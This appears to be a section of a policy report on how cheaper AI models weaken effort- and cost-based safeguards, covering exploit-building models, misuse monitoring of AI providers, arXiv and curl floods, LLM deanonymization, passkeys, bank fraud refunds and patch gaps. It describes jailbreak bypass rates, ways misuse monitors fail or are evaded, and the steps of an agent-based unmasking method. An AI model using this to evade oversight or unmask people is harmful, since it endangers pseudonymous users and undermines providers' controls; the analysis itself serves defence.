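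The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help.

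In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

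So withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its restrictions worked, and discovering 10,000 flaws does not mean they were all repaired. Defenders may also have found many of the same flaws with other models. Even so, a software maker that learns of a flaw in May has a real advantage over a criminal who can't start looking for it until September.

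The interval is now over for that level of ability. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic and OpenAI can't refuse that work because it doesn't go through them. Uren (2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*) reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as acceptance that nobody can keep powerful hacking models from malicious users any longer.

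Each new frontier model starts another interval before open-weight models catch up, though. If that lag stays at six to seven months and developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra should appear around March 2027.

Defenders have no such interval with fraud and propaganda, because small models are already good enough for much of the work. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed to repeat past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with open models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the most demanding campaign was estimated to need.

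Puri measured computing power but did not run the campaigns, so the study can't show that such small models would have fooled anyone. The earlier results on persuasion and phishing suggest that many would. Puri also found that ordinary business and academic uses of AI need more computing power than these campaigns did, so a hardware limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would also block those uses.

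### Stricter safeguards on a cheaper model

OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards when it cut the price in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the new limits may hinder some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. People who do that work can apply for vetted access. The price cut probably didn't prompt the tightening, since OpenAI had also strengthened safeguards for the more expensive GPT-6 Astra in September.

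A bigger price change came from GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller model that OpenAI launched the same day. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, and Sol reached it eleven weeks later at a fifth of Astra's launch price. The two models may differ a good deal in ability, since Critical is only a minimum. But price no longer keeps many people from using a model of this kind, so OpenAI has to rely on refusals, monitoring and vetting.

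### Can providers contain misuse?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models that a provider could contain catastrophic misuse of its service even if every model could be jailbroken. His reasoning is that a serious attack takes many queries, and the provider needs to catch only one. If monitoring catches each harmful query with probability d, the chance of catching someone who needs n queries is

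1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 queries and the provider catches only 5% of them, the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching that person before the last query. Greenblatt assumes staff can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to the provider's biology service, and proposes that the provider check customers' identities there so that a ban or an arrest ends the attempt.

For cybercrime, Greenblatt thinks a provider can tolerate more failures, because the harm comes from large numbers of cheap attacks. He suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require stopping criminals from making more than 100,000 queries, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. Agents have made that estimate obsolete. The third ARTEX operator's agents exchanged four times as many messages as that 100,000-query limit in four days without earning anything.

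In principle, long agent runs should make misuse easier for the provider to detect, because each message is another chance to catch it. A monitor that caught just one malicious message in 1,000 would almost always detect a 10,000-message attack, assuming its chance of catching each message was independent of the others. But if it mistakes a break-in for an authorised security test at the start, it may repeat that mistake on every later message.

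Two other assumptions matter. The first is that a banned user can't easily return. At a 5% detection rate, an account lasts 20 harmful queries on average. A $30 borrowed identity therefore adds $1.50 to the price of each query, while a free account adds nothing. Greenblatt accepts that a provider may not be able to check everyone's identity on its main service. The second assumption is that the attacker needs many answers. If ten are enough, the chance of detection in the bioterrorism example drops from 99.4% to 40%.

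Large numbers of attackers are a problem even when an attack requires 100 queries. If 200 people tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. Greenblatt proposes that a provider with more than three open FBI investigations into such attempts should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, is much more pessimistic. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls it "not practical" to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He considers refusals and filters on hosted models modestly effective, but expects the contest between jailbreakers and providers to continue. More importantly, anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters and retrain the model not to refuse, with little loss of ability, and its developer can't recall it after release. At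 best, he argues, safeguards force well-funded attackers to supply their own computing and accept slightly worse results.

Switching to open-weight models may not burden attackers much. They don't need their own chips, because many companies host these models cheaply. A host can screen its customers as OpenAI does, but a customer it turns away can use the same model through another host. Attackers can still lose a lot of capability by switching to a weaker model, because two models released a few months apart can differ so much that one never breaks into a network and the other always does.

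Greenblatt and Rescorla disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Greenblatt says his measures do nothing about open-weight models, and he would keep the most dangerous models from open release until other defences are strong enough. Rescorla treats open release as a given and would focus on limiting the damage from misuse. Greenblatt judges a provider by whether the total harm done through its own service stays small, even if some criminals get through or go elsewhere, while Rescorla asks whether a capable attacker can get the help somewhere.

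Rescorla is right about phishing, because an attacker can get an adequate model without a provider's permission. Greenblatt's approach can still work against attacks that need GPT-6 Astra, provided OpenAI also catches resellers and stolen accounts. By about next March, though, customers it refuses can expect to be able to download a comparable model.

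## Inboxes, review queues and anonymity that relied on effort

Some protections against misuse exist only because a task is tedious. Writing a scientific paper took weeks, and identifying the person behind an anonymous account took hours of searching. Nobody designed this effort as a safeguard, but it limited how many people bothered.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restricted the people who went far beyond it. That limit is no longer obvious.

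| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Some of the growth is legitimate, since arXiv lets researchers use AI if they disclose it. But moderators are also seeing more thin papers and more single studies split into several papers.

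The practical limit on writing papers disappeared because models became able to write something that looks like a paper. Cheaper tokens had little to do with it. A 7,500-word paper is about 10,000 tokens, which cost 60 cents on GPT-4 in 2023 and cost half a cent on GPT-6 Luna now. Even with many redrafts, the 2023 price would not have deterred an academic who wanted a longer publication list.

AI has also made each paper slower to check. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator could once spot most hopeless papers at a glance. Good prose was a rough sign of good work. Now a paper with missing steps can still have a reasonable abstract and fluent paragraphs, so a moderator has to follow the argument to find the gaps.

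On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators have spent time on them. A paper counts only towards the submitter's limit, not its co-authors'.

October's submissions still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3.7% a month over the previous year. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it, but it didn't reverse the growth.

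A cap per person cuts only the papers above the cap. If person i wants to submit xᵢ papers, the total becomes

total = Σ min(xᵢ, 2)

Suppose 33,000 people submit one paper each and 700 people submit ten each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person removes eight papers from each of the 700, or 14% of the total. If the number of people submitting one paper then grows by 17%, the total returns to about 40,000.

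The cap's effect on the total therefore depends on who is submitting the extra papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Ginsparg had said a year earlier that the surge came mainly from new submitters. A limit of two would barely affect them. Both may be right, but October's total suggests that newcomers account for more of the surge.

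Heavy submitters can also divide their submissions among co-authors, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. A team of five could then submit ten papers a month without breaking the rule.

The cap may still achieve arXiv's narrower aim of sharing moderators' time fairly. Someone with 20 weak papers can now take up only two reviews a month, so other people's papers should wait less. The cap also restricts productive honest researchers, and arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

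### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free, widely used program for transferring data over the internet. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported genuine security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, gave the results in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The bounty had led to 81 real flaws and cost just over $90,000, or about $1,100 per flaw.

In the first half of 2025 the project received about two security reports a week. Only about 5% described a real vulnerability, a much lower share than in earlier years, and about 20% were obvious AI slop. The remaining three-quarters or so were wrong but not clearly written by AI. Stenberg suspected AI use in many of these too, so the 20% is probably too low, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline AI caused.

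Each report takes time to disprove, so even two a week are a burden. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes long, elaborate reports that cite nonexistent functions. If checking a report takes two hours and 5% of reports describe real flaws, maintainers spend 38 hours on false reports for every real flaw.

The sender of a report risks almost nothing. If a report costs $1 in tokens and a real flaw earns $1,100, the sender needs only one valid report in 1,100 to break even. A tenfold price fall would lower the break-even rate to one in 11,000, but a sender who is wrong 99% of the time already makes money.

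Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

By January 2026 the reports were coming faster. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* says seven arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of that month to remove the incentive to send bad reports, and the project moved its vulnerability reporting off the HackerOne platform. The project also warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time.

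Ending the bounty removes the financial motive for speculative reports, but someone who wants credit for finding a flaw can still send one. It also costs careful researchers about $1,100 per flaw and gives them one less reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

A ban on AI would have been worse for security. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The project needed a way to discourage people who didn't check the model's output.

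### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

A pseudonymous account often contains enough clues to identify its owner, such as a city, a job and an unusual hobby. Most people were safe because nobody would spend hours putting the clues together. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this protection practical obscurity and argue that it no longer holds.

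To test this without exposing anyone, the researchers used 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), wrongly named 25 and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right.

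The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. At that rate, investigating 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 to $4,000, compared with $150,000 for an investigator who charged $50 an hour and needed three hours per person.

The sample overstates how well the method works on typical accounts, because people who link their real names are probably less careful about what they post. The agent identified 25% to 52% of the people in two smaller groups of Reddit users, and 72% to 90% of its answers were right. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews with an AI had been partly redacted before release. They judged that it had identified nine, although they couldn't fully verify the matches.

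Lermen and colleagues also built a method for searching large groups. One model extracts personal details from each account's posts. Software converts the details into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the 100 closest candidates. To keep the cost down, a cheap model picks the most likely candidate and a stronger model checks only that one.

The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows how many they found when they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct.

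| Method | Correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% |
| Search for similar profiles | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning by models | 45.1% |

Real searches are harder, because the person may not be in the group at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the group. Let T be the share of those people whom the attacker identifies correctly and F the share the attacker gets wrong. Let G be the share of people without a match whom the attacker names anyway. The share of answers that are right is then

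πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

If T is 50% and both F and G are 3%, about 94% of the answers are right when everyone has a match. If only one target in ten has a match, about 63% are right. An attacker can demand more confidence before naming anyone, but will then find fewer people. A careless attacker may skip that step and accuse the wrong person.

A further price fall matters more for anonymity than for papers or bug reports. At $1 to $4 per profile, identifying everyone on a 10,000-member forum costs $10,000 to $40,000. A government can afford that, but most stalkers and small harassment groups can't. If most of the cost is tokens, a tenfold price fall would cut it to little more than $1,000 to $4,000. A company that valued each identification at $5 could then profit from people who were previously not worth looking up.

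People whose anonymity depended on a search being tedious, including whistleblowers and abuse survivors, now have to assume that someone will do the search. Posting less helps. In one study, researchers who tried to match Reddit users across different film communities succeeded for 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. But deleting old posts doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

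AI providers will find this hard to block because it involves only ordinary requests to summarise, search and compare text. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts. That would slow down an attacker collecting data on a whole forum, but one interested in a single person needs to read only one account.

### Postage paid in computing time

If a safeguard failed because a task became too easy, an obvious remedy is to make the task harder again. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed doing this for email by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the recipient accepted the message. An honest person would barely notice the delay, but a spammer sending millions of messages would not have enough computing time.

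Adam Back's Hashcash is the best-known version. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits. It keeps changing the number until the result starts with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes t seconds limits a computer running non-stop to 86,400/t emails a day.

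They first assumed that spammers bought their own computers. Each computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wanted another $1 a day from it as income. At 0.1 cents per email, a price spammers had charged in the past, a computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in that $2. To keep it from sending that many, the puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds per email.

But spammers could also use other people's computers, which they had taken over with viruses. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and a target of one spam email for every 100 legitimate ones. With 25 billion legitimate emails a day, the sum is

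25 billion × 1% ÷ 1 million = 250 spam emails per machine per day

86,400 ÷ 250 = 346 seconds per email

The average computer sending legitimate email would then spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its 60 emails. Many senders would need far longer. In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average. Because people also tend to send email in bursts, the puzzle would have delayed 13% of customers during their busy hours.

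The owners of the hijacked machines would have paid for the spammers' electricity. An attacker with stolen access to a computer or an AI model has the same advantage over any safeguard that requires users to spend computing time.

Back replied in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that senders should solve a puzzle only when writing to someone for the first time. Most email probably goes between people who already know each other, so honest senders could tolerate a harder puzzle. He conceded that online shops, which write to many new customers, would still have a problem. He also expected spam to continue but become better targeted. Laurie answered in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such changes might alter the calculation but would add a lot of complexity.

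Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed setting puzzle difficulty by the sender's reputation instead. New senders and known spammers would get a hard puzzle, and senders with a clean record would get an easy one. Liu cites an estimate that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious, which makes it reasonable to suspect newcomers. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring puzzles only for messages that a spam filter had already flagged.

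Both proposals reduce the burden on honest senders, but they rely on the reputation system or filter to tell those senders from spammers. Years later, Clayton wrote in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that it was a mistake to expect a puzzle to separate good senders from bad ones. According to CircleID, Dwork also came to agree that hijacked machines had made puzzles unusable for email.

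### Who pays when a cost returns

A charge in money avoids one weakness of Hashcash, because the charge doesn't shrink as computing gets cheaper. It can be a fee that everyone pays to submit something, or a refundable deposit that people lose only if the reviewer rejects their submission. Proof of personhood makes a ban or a cap harder to escape by requiring each account to belong to a different real person, ideally without revealing that person's name.

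curl's old bounty of about $1,100 shows how these compare. Suppose a careless reporter is right 1% of the time and a careful one is right half the time. For proof of personhood, assume that the project bans anyone after five invalid reports in a row and that the careless reporter then borrows another identity for $30. The table shows the average profit per report, leaving out tokens and the reporter's time.

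| Measure | Careless reporter | Careful reporter |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | $11 | $550 |
| $20 fee | −$9 | $530 |
| $20 deposit, lost if the report is invalid | −$9 | $540 |
| Proof of personhood | about $5 | $550 |

The deposit deters careless reporters as effectively as the fee does and costs careful ones half as much. But $20 is nearly four hours' pay at the Russian wage used in the phishing calculations, and about 35 minutes' pay at the US wage. The project would also have to hold the money and settle disputes over which reports were valid. If it kept the deposits from rejected reports, some reporters would suspect it of rejecting them for the money.

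A $10 fee on arXiv's October submissions would have totaled about $420,000. Universities could easily pay the fee, but researchers without funding would have more trouble. A deposit would give authors a financial reason to appeal every rejection, and September's submissions had already produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Proof of personhood would stop one person from using several accounts to get around the cap, but it wouldn't stop five real co-authors from submitting two papers each.

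arXiv already imposes a cost that isn't money. Since January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, an email address from a research institution was enough. A model can't produce an endorsement as easily as it can produce a paper, though it can write the message asking for one. The burden falls on newcomers who don't know anyone in the field, and on established authors who have to read strangers' work before vouching for it.

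None of these measures would protect pseudonymous users, because someone trying to identify them submits nothing to charge for or refuse. Only the website that holds the posts can make reading them in bulk more expensive. Charging for bulk access would also affect archives and researchers, and checking the identity of the website's users would create a record linking each pseudonym to a real person.

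## Login, payment and patching controls

Other safeguards take effect after the attacker's model has done its work, when someone logs in, sends money or installs an update.

### Why a passkey defeats a convincing fake page

Phishing works because people can type a password into any page. One-time codes have the same weakness, since a fake page can forward the code to the real site within seconds.

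A passkey is a pair of linked keys that replaces the password. When someone registers with a website, their phone or computer creates both keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. A hardware key does the same on a small device that plugs into the computer. To log in:

1. The website sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the site the user is actually visiting.
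3. The device looks for a key registered to that site and, once the user approves, computes a signature = Sign(private key, challenge, site address).
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake site, the user's device finds no matching passkey. If the attacker forwards a challenge from the real site, the browser includes the fake site's address in the data to be signed, so the real site would reject the signature. The user doesn't have to notice anything wrong. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, 54% of people clicked on AI-written emails, but those clicks wouldn't give an attacker a usable login to an account that accepts only passkeys.

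Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft systems, cites Microsoft's finding that 97% of identity attacks are attempts to guess passwords. Passkeys stop these too, if the website no longer accepts passwords. But most guesses fail, so passkeys would not necessarily prevent 97% of account takeovers.

Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the rise. But over the same months, payments made without the account holder's permission fell 17% to 1.64 million cases, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That count comes from the trade association UK Finance and includes only cases in which money was lost, so criminals may be taking over more accounts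 while banks stop more of the payments. Neither total measures how many takeovers passkeys prevented.

Passkeys on phones people already own cost little per user. A company that bought two $30 hardware keys for each of 1,000 employees would pay $60,000, plus the cost of replacing lost keys. That cost doesn't rise when phishing emails get cheaper to produce.

### Recovery desks and stolen sessions

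People lose their phones, so websites need another way for them to log in. Microsoft (2026) describes a group it calls Storm-2949 that appears to have started password resets in other people's names and then persuaded those people to approve the login prompts, which didn't require a fake login page.

This kind of attack depends on conversation, so cheaper inference lowers its cost. The automated scam calls in the ViKing experiment cost about 39 cents each. If a takeover earned $500 and the calls were the only cost, the attacker would break even with one success in about 1,280 calls. If only the price of text and speech models then fell tenfold, one success in about 4,300 calls would be enough.

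A help desk can resist attackers by refusing to restore access based on a conversation alone. It can instead require a second hardware key registered in advance, or an in-person visit. Both are slow for an honest employee who has lost a phone while travelling.

Attackers can also wait until the user has logged in, then use malware to copy the session cookie, the data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. The copied cookie may let them use the account without the passkey. Websites can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner or tying them to one device.

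A thief can also get around a passkey by stealing the phone that holds it and unlocking the phone. According to data from the security company BioCatch in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), fraud with stolen devices rose 112% in 2025, while malware declined.

Programs also log in to other programs, using secrets that nobody types. According to Microsoft, the ARTEX users who searched public code for such secrets then used them to act inside organisations as the applications the secrets belonged to. A passkey can't stop this because no person is logging in. Cheaper inference makes the search cheaper, so the owner has to remove the secret from public view and replace it.

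### Payments the victim makes

Login controls don't help when the real account holder sends the money. British banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In the first half of 2026, UK Finance recorded 138,345 cases, 25% more than a year earlier, and losses of £316 million, up 22%. Purchase scams, in which the goods usually never arrive, made up 69% of the cases, with an average loss of about £690. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at £126.3 million.

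British banks check the payee's name before a transfer. If a customer enters a builder's name but the account belongs to a money mule, the bank warns that the names don't match. This should work well against fake invoices. It works less well when the victim expects to pay a stranger, or when the scammer has prepared an excuse for the mismatch, which a model can write for almost nothing.

UK Finance's 2025 figures fit this pattern. Losses from invoice, fake-boss and impersonation scams fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the lows to banks' spending on prevention and customer education, and the figures don't isolate the effect of name checks.

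Banks can also hold a suspicious payment while they question the customer, which gives the victim time to think or talk to someone else. Branch staff called the police 12,034 times in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses, about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for gutter work came in to pay another £15,000, and police arrested the roofers waiting outside. But a scammer can coach a victim on what to tell the bank, and a model could do that coaching during the hold.

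Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud. The main rules are:

- The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim.
- The sending firm normally has five business days to pay the victim, and may deduct up to £100.
- A firm can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.
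- The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

Because a refund takes nothing from the criminal, it can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to stop it. The half that the receiving bank pays matters most, because that bank holds the mule's account and previously had little to lose. The rule therefore gives it a reason to block cash-out, which Herley considered the bottleneck in bank theft.

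### Did mandatory refunds reduce fraud?

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned an outside evaluation. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scams in the first year was 21% below the 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

UK Finance's totals rose over much the same period:

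| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier: domestic scams, by date of payment | £73 million a year lower | −21% since 2023 |
| UK Finance: all APP losses, by date the claim closed, 2025 | £576.4 million | +19% on 2024 |
| UK Finance: same measure, first half of 2026 | £316 million | +22% on first half of 2025 |
| Regulator: refundable claims closed, first quarter of 2026 | 58,400 | +5% on previous quarter |

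Much of the difference comes from whether claims are grouped by the date the bank closed them or the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments from before the rule. UK Finance (2026) replied that data by payment date is also incomplete, because it omits the newest long-running scams. Frontier accepts that it can't yet assess those scams.

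The delay explains the 2026 figures less well, because most of the cases were purchase scams, and buyers usually notice within weeks that their goods haven't arrived. Small scams are therefore probably increasing again. Frontier found that low-value scams increased from spring 2025, although the regulator's narrower count of refundable claims was lower in early 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025.

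It is also hard to say how much of the initial fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once. Frontier points out that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. The new incentive should produce that pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to improve in the next without any change in policy.

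### Cost, carelessness and fraud moving elsewhere

Frontier's estimates, in millions of pounds a year, show how narrow the net benefit could be:

| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scams | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Expected fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
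| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier thinks the true benefit is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly through scammers' use of AI. That is plausible, but Frontier couldn't measure it. The burden was also uneven. At one firm, the extra refunds came to 2.6% of revenue.

Victims benefited. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. UK Finance, which counts a wider range of payments, reports that victims lost £316 million in the first half of 2026 (the matching figure is a coincidence) and got back 65% of it.

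Critics worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence because they told Frontier that it was hard to reject claims on this ground. A better reason to doubt the critics is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they haven't heard of. A survey of more than 1,500 adults, described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, found that refunded victims felt more vigilant afterwards, though they may not have acted more carefully.

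Customers can also invent scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, and a few suspect the true share is higher and rising. A model could make false claims more convincing by writing weeks of fake messages between a victim and a scammer.

The evidence that fraud moved elsewhere is stronger. After several stable years, losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the refund rule. Romance-baiting scams, in which models save the most labour, often end in a fake cryptocurrency investment, so they may fall outside the rule.

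Banks object that they alone pay for scams that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks. UK Finance wants those companies to contribute, and wants online marketplaces to verify sellers. When it shared intelligence with one large platform, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. According to Seers of Reuters, the UK is still the only country that requires refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

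The break-even formula shows how much a bank would have to stop to cancel out a fall in token prices. If a bank blocks a share b of the money a scam would otherwise bring in, the scammer's break-even success rate rises from c/g to c/(g(1 − b)). For a tenfold fall in inference prices:

| Inference's share of the scammer's cost | Cost after the fall | Share of money banks must block to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
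| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 19% | 81% |

Banks already stop about 70% of attempted unauthorised fraud by value. Matching that rate would be much harder when the customer insists on making the payment.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to look for the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware group, Storm-1175, that specialises in attacking systems between a fix's release and its installation, and sometimes goes from break-in to ransomware within 24 hours.

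Cheap inference can speed up the comparison and make more flaws worth attacking. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox flaws with unshipped fixes cost about $1,000 each. At that price, trying to build an attack for each of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026 would cost about $35 million. If prices fell tenfold, the total would be $3.5 million, although many of the flaws would be useless to an attacker.

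*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) tracked when evidence of real attacks first appeared. The repair figures come from Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations, as reported by CyberScoop. They cover critical flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already exploited.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
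| Attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to install a fix everywhere | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Listed flaws fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, before a typical organisation would have finished patching, so defenders cannot count on having 37 days to spare. The 43-day figure also presumably excludes flaws that organisations never fully fixed.

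The drop from 120 to 80 days doesn't prove that attackers got faster, either. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, so more of the flaws available to attack were new, which by itself lowers the median. The number attacked within 31 days barely changed from 2024 and 2025. But Garrity's data stops in June 2026, before the release of ARTEX and GLM-5.3, so it can't show the effect of either.

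Slow patching already accounts for most of the exposure. If an organisation takes 43 days to patch and attackers need ten, it is exposed for 33 days. If cheaper models cut the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days. Patching in three days, the shortest deadline CISA recommends for the most dangerous flaws, would reduce it to two days. An organisation that patches late also has to look for intruders who are already inside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time before intruders are discovered at 14 days, up from 11.

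### Can defenders use the same cheap inference?

Defenders pay the same token prices as attackers but have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code, can test it without setting off alarms, and may qualify for models that criminals can't use. A single fix can protect every customer who installs it. Garrity concludes that, for now, advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

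In Garrity's data, attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that people found with AI help. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws, which suggests that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. The similar share isn't evidence that defenders fixed them in time.

People check and fix software flaws much more slowly than AI models find them. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find flaws. Garrity could match only 126 of them to published flaws. Some of the others may be false alarms or duplicates, or may still be waiting for a fix. Garrity sees the gap as a sign of hype, but it could equally show that people can't process findings as quickly as a model produces them.

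Cheaper tokens may help attackers more than defenders. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on inference and gets ten reports of flaws, five of them real. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends five hours checking each report and 20 hours fixing and testing each real flaw. The labour costs $15,000, so a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the total by less than 6%. An attacker running the same search needs only one usable flaw and can ignore the rest. If models also check the reports and write the fixes, the company's costs fall much further, but someone still has to make sure an update doesn't break anything.

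Customers then have to install the patch. Security Point Break (2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total grew from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) describes defenders as working harder and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied much of the repair data and sells patching tools, but the figures support the description.

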